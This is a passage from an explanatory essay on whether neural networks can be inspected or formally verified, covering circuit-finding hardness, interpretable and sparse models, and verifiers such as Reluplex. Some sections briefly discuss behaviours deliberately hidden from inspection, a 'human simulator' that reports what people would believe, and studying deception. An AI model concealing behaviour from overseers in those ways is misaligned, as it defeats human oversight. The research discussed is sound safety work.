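Easier questions can still be useful. An engineer can switch off the units one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, which takes at most 512 steps. The units still on just before the change form a circuit, and that circuit needs the last unit removed. Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit quasi-minimal because it may still contain many units that contribute nothing. They suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components whose loss makes little difference, often finds interesting circuits because it is well suited to this easier problem.

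They also proved that it is tractable to find units that respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another, such as pictures with and without a bicycle. It is also feasible to check whether a behaviour would survive no matter which units in a chosen group were removed, if the group is small, because 20 units have only about a million subsets.

A software copy of a brain might be harder to inspect than the layered networks in the other proofs, which are at least quick to run. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) studies simplified circuits of the kind neuroscientists consider and proves that even simulating them is intractable in general.

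### Compressibility: is there a short explanation to find?

A useful explanation of a system has to be shorter than the system, so a complete copy of a network's weights doesn't explain the network. Most conceivable systems have no such explanation.

Consider systems that answer yes or no on the basis of ten inputs, each of them 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of inputs, and a system can give either answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems. A complete table of a system's answers takes 1,024 bits. Suppose that an explanation may be at most 100 bits long, roughly a dozen characters of text. The number of possible explanations is

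1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1.

A system that answers 1,024 yes-or-no questions can be fully described by a 1,024-bit table of its answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible systems. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ explanations of up to 100 bits, so even if each describes a different system, they cover fewer than one system in 10²⁷⁷. Writing the explanations in a better language would change which systems have short ones, but would not raise this limit. Explanations of up to 1,000 bits, almost as long as the table, still cover fewer than one system in eight million. If an explanation may be wrong about a tenth of the answers, each one fits at most 2⁴⁸⁰ systems, so all the explanations of up to 100 bits together fit fewer than 2⁵⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ systems.

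Trained networks may be exceptions because training selects them for doing well at a task, not at random, and most tasks have regularities. The single rule that Shahnazari and colleagues found could match their network's score because poles and carts obey simple laws. However, the rule explains how to succeed at the task, and the network may push the cart differently than the rule would in many states. Some knowledge has no such regularity. A language model that can name every country's capital has to store nearly 200 names because no rule generates them. Researchers might explain briefly how it looks up a capital, but a list of the ones it gets wrong could be long.

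### Do surprising networks always have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center, which also devised the SmartVault example, gives a more general reason for optimism in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be threes, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation. A trained network does far better on its training data than one with random weights, and the center expects the trained network's structure to contain the explanation.

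The center makes this precise using reversible circuits, which are made of logic gates, unlike the groups of units inside a network. A reversible circuit turns each string of 3n bits into another string so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

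The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a piece of text, and that two things are true of it:

- For every circuit with the property, some text of reasonable length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no text does.

The text has the role of an explanation. Reasonable length means that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

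If the figure were 100%, the text would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. At 99%, the text can be an argument that merely makes the property plausible. For example, learning that a circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other 20 raises the chance that it has the property from one in 10⁴⁴⁵ to about 37%. The checker has to accept such a circuit when it has the property, so it will probably also accept similar ones that don't.

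The center rejected an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 for every input, partly because the checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and needed no explanation. In the current version, testing is hopeless for large n, because a typical circuit would rarely violate the property. With n = 100, it would do so on only about one relevant input in 10³⁰.

There is little evidence for the conjecture so far. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, reported that when he and his colleagues generated small circuits with the property in one particular way, the reason was obvious at a glance, but small circuits may be a poor guide to large ones. Jacob Hilton has clarified that the principle allows for luck. Someone who considers 1,024 possibilities that each have a 1% chance should expect about ten to come true for no reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*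 (2025) proves that, given one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms, which makes the conjecture more important but not more likely to be true.

Even if the conjecture is true, designers might understand no more than they do now. The text could be longer than the circuit, and perhaps nobody could find it. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that other programs can use to estimate the risk of rare disasters or notice when a network produces an answer in an unusual way. It isn't looking for explanations that people can follow, because it doubts that the parts of a network that matter for safety will always make sense to people. If this worked, people could have good reason to trust a network that none of its designers understood, which would weaken the confidence version of the claim.

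In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*). A million random inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a billion, so a method that beat sampling could be valuable for rare failures, where testing is weakest. The work is based on a belief called the matching sampling principle. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this principle has since led to many specific technical problems and now shapes most of the programme.

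### Identifiability: does the evidence single out one explanation?

Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "first on, second off" and for "first off, second on", and accept either. Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, so researchers cannot tell from the network's behaviour which one it uses. An explanation of the network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, including what researchers see inside the network.

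Researchers have tested whether looking inside a network is enough to identify a single explanation of how it works. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation on simple logical functions, like the one with the switches, and applied the field's usual standards. The explanations were not unique in any of the ways they examined. Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in several places.

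What a network computes can be ambiguous because its activations come without labels. For example, a unit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but "or" if "high" stands for false. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that researchers can always get another circuit by adding a part that does nothing, unless they insist on the smallest circuit, which is intractable to find.

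Differences like these are often harmless. If two explanations agree about what the network will do in every case, including after any change to its parts, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. The differences matter more when a network has two separate routes to the same answer. An engineer who corrects a fault in one route may see no improvement, because the other still produces the wrong answer. The most dangerous explanations agree on every case anyone has tested but disagree on one that will come up in use, as with the direct translator and the human simulator in the SmartVault.

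Larger networks may have the same problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites research on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in which one method found markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The network may handle the paraphrases differently, or the method may be unstable. Either way, an engineer should not treat the circuit found for one wording as a general explanation of the behaviour.

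*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more sweeping result. To show that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers often construct a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then check that changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Under assumptions that Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable, some map will pass this check for any network and any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself, so passing the check with such a map is not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

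Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. A linear map is too simple to do much of the computation itself. But the restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly. If some of it is stored in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The evidence can therefore single out an explanation only if researchers assume something about how networks represent information, and they have to support that assumption separately.

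Two mechanisms may also differ in an important way that no efficient method can detect. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this as possible in theory and a serious problem for many approaches to alignment, though it says a contrived example might interest only theorists. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some behaviours can be deliberately hidden so that no efficient inspection can find them.

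### What worst-case results imply for ordinary networks

A proof that a problem is hard rules out a method that is fast for every network, but not one that is fast for nearly all the networks people train. Barceló and colleagues proved that multilayer networks are hard to explain by showing that they can imitate any logical formula, including the formulas that encode the most difficult puzzles. There is no obvious reason why a network trained to steer a car would contain one of those difficult formulas.

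A problem that is hard in theory can often be solved in practice. One example is the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, yet programs now solve many of the large cases that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some circuit questions, such as finding a small circuit for a single input, can be translated efficiently into this problem, so interpretability researchers could use those programs to answer them.

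Trained networks might also have a structure that makes them easier to inspect. For example, if a network contains many small circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the network. But poor results from today's methods are weak evidence about what better ones could do.

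The results on compressibility and identifiability apply to typical systems, not just worst cases. Almost every possible system lacks a short explanation, and trained networks can have one only because training favours unusual systems. The theorem about maps covers ordinary networks as well as contrived ones, so researchers cannot assume that a typical network will be easier to inspect. They need evidence about how the particular network they are studying stores information. Hidden behaviours, by contrast, are a concern mainly when somebody has a motive to hide them, so they are more of a problem for a company that buys a network than for one that trained its own on data it trusts.

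Designers have some choice about which systems they have to inspect. An aircraft engineer who can't verify a program can reject it and ask for a simpler one instead of finding a cleverer way to verify it.

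## Can systems be built to be inspectable, and at what cost?

AI researchers have long expected a trade-off between a system's transparency and its performance. Nusser, whom MIRI quotes, wrote in 2009 that the methods with the best predictive performance are usually hard to interpret, while interpretable methods such as rules, decision trees and linear models usually predict less well. Schultz and Cronin had already graphed this trade-off in 2003, with the most widely useful methods at the opaque end. If the trade-off holds everywhere, anyone who insists on transparency will have to accept more errors.

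### Where a simple model loses nothing

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She reproduces a graph of the supposed trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and points out that its axes have no units and that it is not based on data.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A program called CORELS produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

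- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the county's data, the two methods make both kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed arrests, at similar rates. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

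(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Finding the best rule list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS uses theorems to skip most candidate lists, and it found the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

A short list is also less likely to contain clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

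The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. It therefore shows that three rules can match a secret formula, but not that they can match the best neural network. Her other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one that Rudin and her colleagues entered won a prize. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms performed within 1% of one another. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved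 the predictions significantly.

Rudin suggests a general reason why simple models might do so well. A limited set of records rarely determines one best model, and if many different models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model.

Rudin's evidence holds mainly for structured data, such as tables whose columns have clear meanings like age or debt. She accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images, where no short rule about individual pixels can identify a sparrow. Her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, and users can see which comparisons determined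 the answer. But the networks are only partly transparent, because what counts as similar still depends on layers of learned weights.

The limits of the evidence matter for regulation. Rudin considers a rule banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That might be reasonable for parole decisions, but it would amount to a ban on black boxes for driverless car vision, because nobody knows how to prove that a comparable interpretable model is impossible.

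### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI wanted transparency in systems far more general than a parole score. In 2017 it began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and it does not favour weights that people can understand. Nate Soares wrote in a 2018 update that MIRI was seeking new foundations for optimisation "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". Alignability here means how easily designers can direct a system towards the goals they intend.

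Soares hoped to find methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but he was not trying to match its efficiency. He warned that the work would not produce software that could recognize cat pictures any time soon. The researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a language that strictly controls what kind of data each part of a program can handle. They kept the technical details private.

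MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly to finish before others built very powerful AI. Soares was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, and some of the staff still hoped to rescue the work. So little of it was published that outsiders can't tell which was to blame. A few years of work by one small organisation is weak evidence that the goal is impossible, but the project produced no alternative to gradient descent that engineers could use.

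### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

A less radical approach is to keep gradient descent and restrict the networks it can produce. In an ordinary network, which researchers call dense, nearly every weight is different from zero. Each unit is therefore connected to all the units in the next layer, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which each unit has only a few connections. The models learned to predict Python code, and each training step worked as follows:

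1. The training algorithm adjusts all the weights as usual.
2. In each table of weights, the program keeps a fixed share of them, choosing those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and shrinks gradually over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A weight set to zero can come back if a later adjustment pushes it far enough from zero, so training determines which connections remain as well as how strong they are. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at once.

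They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They gave every node in the network a switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. A node that is switched off always outputs its average value over the training data. A search then adjusts the switches to minimise

(error on the task) + c × (number of nodes left on),

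where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch that jumps between off and on gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ran the reverse test, switching off only the circuit, and the model did very badly at the task.

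One of the tasks was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later component, an attention head, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the quotation has to close.

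Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In simplified terms, two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 pieces of text but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the complete model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Tests with only short lists would have missed this fault, but anyone who understood the circuit could have predicted which inputs would cause it.

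### The cost in computing power and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow this gap, but much of it comes from the hardware. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, these units mostly multiply by zero. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

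Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller, but it also makes its predictions worse if the total number of weights stays the same. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, because training has more possible connections to choose from. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, but think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most advanced systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes both size and the computation required as unsolved problems.

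Sparse models might instead help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other kind of mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would cost less than explaining everything a model does.

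A model's high-level goals may be much harder to trace than its handling of punctuation. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), leogao's forum post announcing the research, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind such goals. Those circuits presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels used for punctuation.

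### Do the small circuits show how the model works?

Switching off the rest of a network changes the conditions in which a circuit operates, so the circuit might reach the right answer in a way that the complete model does not. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test. If a node is irrelevant to a task, replacing its output with any value it normally takes, not just its average, should not affect the answer. Their successful prediction about long lists is better evidence, because they confirmed it on the complete model.

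*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the problem in models trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs. These models have about 416 million weights, of which as many as 90% are zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero. At that size, too, researchers' conclusions about a circuit depend on how they extract it. Small circuits may not be easy to understand, either. In one comparison of image classifiers, the sparse networks had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but their individual neurons were no easier to interpret.

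Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose a short rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the effect of zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

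By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model by Drori had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. The successful rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

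Limiting the number of active neurons may add less overhead than limiting the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to guess which passages would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an equally accurate dense model and 50% for random guessing. The more readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model, which had 1,024. Nobody knows whether the overhead would stay this low in a large model trained on ordinary text.

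### Giving every part a defined meaning

After training a sparse network, researchers still have to find out what each part means. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has called for systems built from parts with well-defined meanings from the start. Probabilistic programming is one way to build them. Programmers write down how they think the world produces the data, including the uncertainties, and a general-purpose algorithm infers the likely causes from the data.

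Russell, Nimar Arora and Erik Sudderth used this approach in NET-VISA, which analyses signals from the global network of stations that listens for nuclear tests. The model describes where earthquakes and explosions tend to occur, how long their waves take to reach each station, how likely the station is to detect them, and how often it reports noise. The program infers the most probable set of events from the stations' reports. In tests on real data, it missed far fewer events than the software in use at the time. If the program misplaces an earthquake, a seismologist can check whether the assumed travel time was wrong. NET-VISA is capable and has readable parts, but it depends on physics that people already understood. Nobody has written a comparable description of how people produce ordinary language, and no system built this way can do what a large language model does.

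Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more general system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, weighting each theory by its probability. If a theory with a 90% probability implies that a planned action is harmless, and another with a 10% probability implies an even chance of disaster, the system should report a 5% risk. It could block another AI's action whenever the risk was too high.

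These theories are meant to be open to examination, unlike the sealed hypotheses in the diamond example. But there are too many possible theories to calculate their probabilities exactly, so neural networks would have to estimate them. Someone could then read a theory without being able to tell why the network gave it a high probability. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not describe a complete working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop one.

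### From readable parts to a readable whole

Even if every part of a system is clear, the whole may not be. MIRI notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concepts isn't necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. Size is a problem even when the parts do match familiar concepts. An engineer who spent a minute on each of 100,000 clear rules would need about ten months of full-time work to read them once. Checking the roughly five billion pairs of rules for interactions at the same pace would take about 40,000 years.

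How much this matters depends on how the rules combine. Rudin describes a lender that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as having at least four bad debts. The lender can give a refused applicant a completely accurate one-line reason. But an approval requires every condition to be false, and no single line shows whether the conditions together exclude nearly everyone in a poor district. In an "otherwise" list like the one from CORELS, even a single line can't be read alone, because rule 50,000 applies only to people whom the previous 49,999 rules did not cover.

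Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method would run into the same difficulty even if it worked perfectly, because it would produce ten million short descriptions for a network with ten million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues expect that people would need automated tools to understand very large circuits. The counting argument about explanations also suggests that some complex behaviour may have no short description at all.

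Programmers manage large programs by dividing them into modules, each with a stated job. Someone who uses a sorting module needs to know that it returns a list in order, but not how. This works only if the module does its stated job and nothing else that affects the rest of the program. Sparse training doesn't ensure this. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so a neuron described as detecting quotation marks may also do other things. In conventional software, too, each module has to be checked against its description, and in a program with thousands of modules, computers have to do much of the checking.

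## Can a formal proof take the place of human understanding?

A computer can check some systems thoroughly enough to produce a mathematical proof. A proof about behaviour requires the system's code or weights, a specification, and a model of the environment. To prove that the pole-balancing network never drops the pole, an engineer would need its roughly 67,000 weights, a statement such as "the pole stays within 0.21 radians of upright", and equations for how the pole and cart move when pushed.

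People can know that a network has a certain property even if nobody understands the network, because a solver can prove it. A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The proof requires access to the network's weights, but not an understanding of them. Rice's theorem rules out a solver that works for every program, but not one that works for certain kinds of network.

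People still need to understand the specification and the model of the environment. Somebody has to decide what the system should do and what to assume about how its surroundings behave, and a mistake in either can make a correct proof useless.

### What Reluplex proved about collision avoidance

An early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had a table of about two gigabytes that listed the advice for every situation. They found that 45 small neural networks could replace it in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

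Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and speeds vary continuously, so any set of tests leaves gaps. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to close these gaps with proofs. They did not try to understand the networks, and wrote that the structure of large networks makes them "incomprehensible to humans".

The solver looks for a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the specification. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification. The search is difficult mainly because each unit can be either on (passing on its total) or off (passing on zero). Once the solver has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to multiplication and addition, and standard methods can search it quickly.

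Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1. One unit receives x, another receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a solver can consider the cases separately. If only one unit is on, the output is either x or −x, and both are at most 1. If both units are off, the output is 0. They can't both be on, because x and −x can't both be positive.

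Each unit can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by letting units be temporarily inconsistent with their inputs and correcting them as it searches. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for units it has had to correct repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the rest.

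The solver, Reluplex, proved that none of 42 networks would ever advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. It also proved for 41 of 45 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four, and the 45 checks took about 110 hours of computing altogether. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table. This confirmed a fault seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

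Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided this was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn. The solver could show that the property failed, but only people who knew what the system was for could see that the specification was too strict.

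None of these results proves that two aircraft won't collide, because they cover only the advice and not how the aircraft respond to it. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on how the aircraft move, which would supply the model of the environment.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a total time limit of six hours, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Part of the speed comes from better hardware.

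The winning program, α,β-CROWN, works mainly with ranges. If a unit computes 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the result must lie between −1 and 2. The program carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, and if the final range satisfies the specification, the proof is finished. Simple ranges can be too wide. If b always equals a, for example, the result lies between 0 and 1. The program therefore tracks how values depend on one another, and splits the problem into cases when its ranges are still too wide.

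α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. Under each property, the label stays the same if certain pixels change by no more than a given amount. This is a much weaker statement than "the network recognises dogs", which nobody knows how to specify.

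The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. One set of 60 tasks, chosen to include hard ones, uses image classifiers that their designers trained to make proofs easier. The winner solved 38 of them. The most accurate of these classifiers labels about 85% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only about 60% of the test images that the label is correct and that tiny changes to the pixels would not change it.

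Transformers are even harder to verify. The two in the competition's vision benchmark have fewer than 80,000 weights each because their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. GPT-3 had more than two million times as many. The gap between the benchmark's specification and what a reliable autonomous AI would need is even wider, since the benchmark requires only that an image keep its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

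A proof also depends on the program that produced it. The competition's organisers marked 94 answers by one tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Even the winner had one such answer, on a benchmark for testing the verifiers. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its results at every step, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold when the network runs.

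The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The organisers found no wrong answers, but people who had an AI write their verifier may not understand the verifier very well either.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, so some researchers have made verifiers output their proofs for a separate program to check step by step. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so engineers need to trust less code. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

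### How understanding shortens a proof

The simplest way to prove a claim about a network is to have a computer try every possible input. This requires no insight into how the network works, but the number of inputs must be small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked how much shorter a proof becomes when people know how the network works.

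Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so a computer can measure each model's accuracy exactly by testing them all. But every extra number multiplies the work by 64, and with ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences.

The researchers then examined the weights and worked out the method. Each model has one attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the text contributes to the output. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much as 40. It copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

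This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the sequences. Gross and colleagues proved that for transformers of this design, they only had to check sequences containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model handles all the relevant sequences of this kind correctly, it must also handle those with more different numbers correctly. For an even shorter proof, they used the fact that attention rises steeply with size. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the researchers could treat them together and assume the worst about what they contribute.

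| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction described below | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they replace exact calculations with pessimistic assumptions.

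The correction in the last two rows shows how knowledge of the mechanism can improve a guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose two parts of a calculation both depend on the number y. A quick proof finds the worst value of each part separately, so it may assume that y is 3 in one part and 60 in the other, which is impossible. If researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on y, they can move the second part's average for each value of y into the first part. Treating the parts separately then weakens the guarantee much less. This correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy in these models.

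Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and checked the approach on another 604 models that handled sequences of other lengths. To measure how much understanding a proof used, they counted the values that someone would still have to observe to describe the model's behaviour completely. Shorter proofs generally left fewer of these values. Trying every sequence leaves about a billion, while the proof that uses three different numbers leaves about 16,000.

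The rule that larger numbers get more attention describes the head's behaviour almost completely, but not exactly. In models that followed the rule more closely, proofs of the same kind and length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge network explanations that researchers have found by other methods. It lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues as part of the same approach.

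### What unexplained noise does to a guarantee

Even in these tiny models, the researchers could find no pattern in some of the weights. This noise makes little difference in practice, because errors from different parts of the network mostly cancel out. But a proof can't rely on that unless somebody can show why it happens.

If 100 small errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total will typically be about 10 in size, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. This gap grows when errors pass through several layers. If each of ten layers might multiply an error by ten, the proof has to allow for a ten-billionfold increase, even if the layers hardly increase the error in practice.

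When Gross and colleagues simplified the tables of weights that determine attention, the error in each table was small. But they assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, which made their limit on the total error orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. Elsewhere, a crude limit on the leftover error reduced a guarantee of 63% to about 0.0003%, although the part of the network they were approximating has almost no influence on the answer.

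They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research won't fully solve the problem, which is likely to be worse in large networks with many layers. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, is looking for arguments of this kind.

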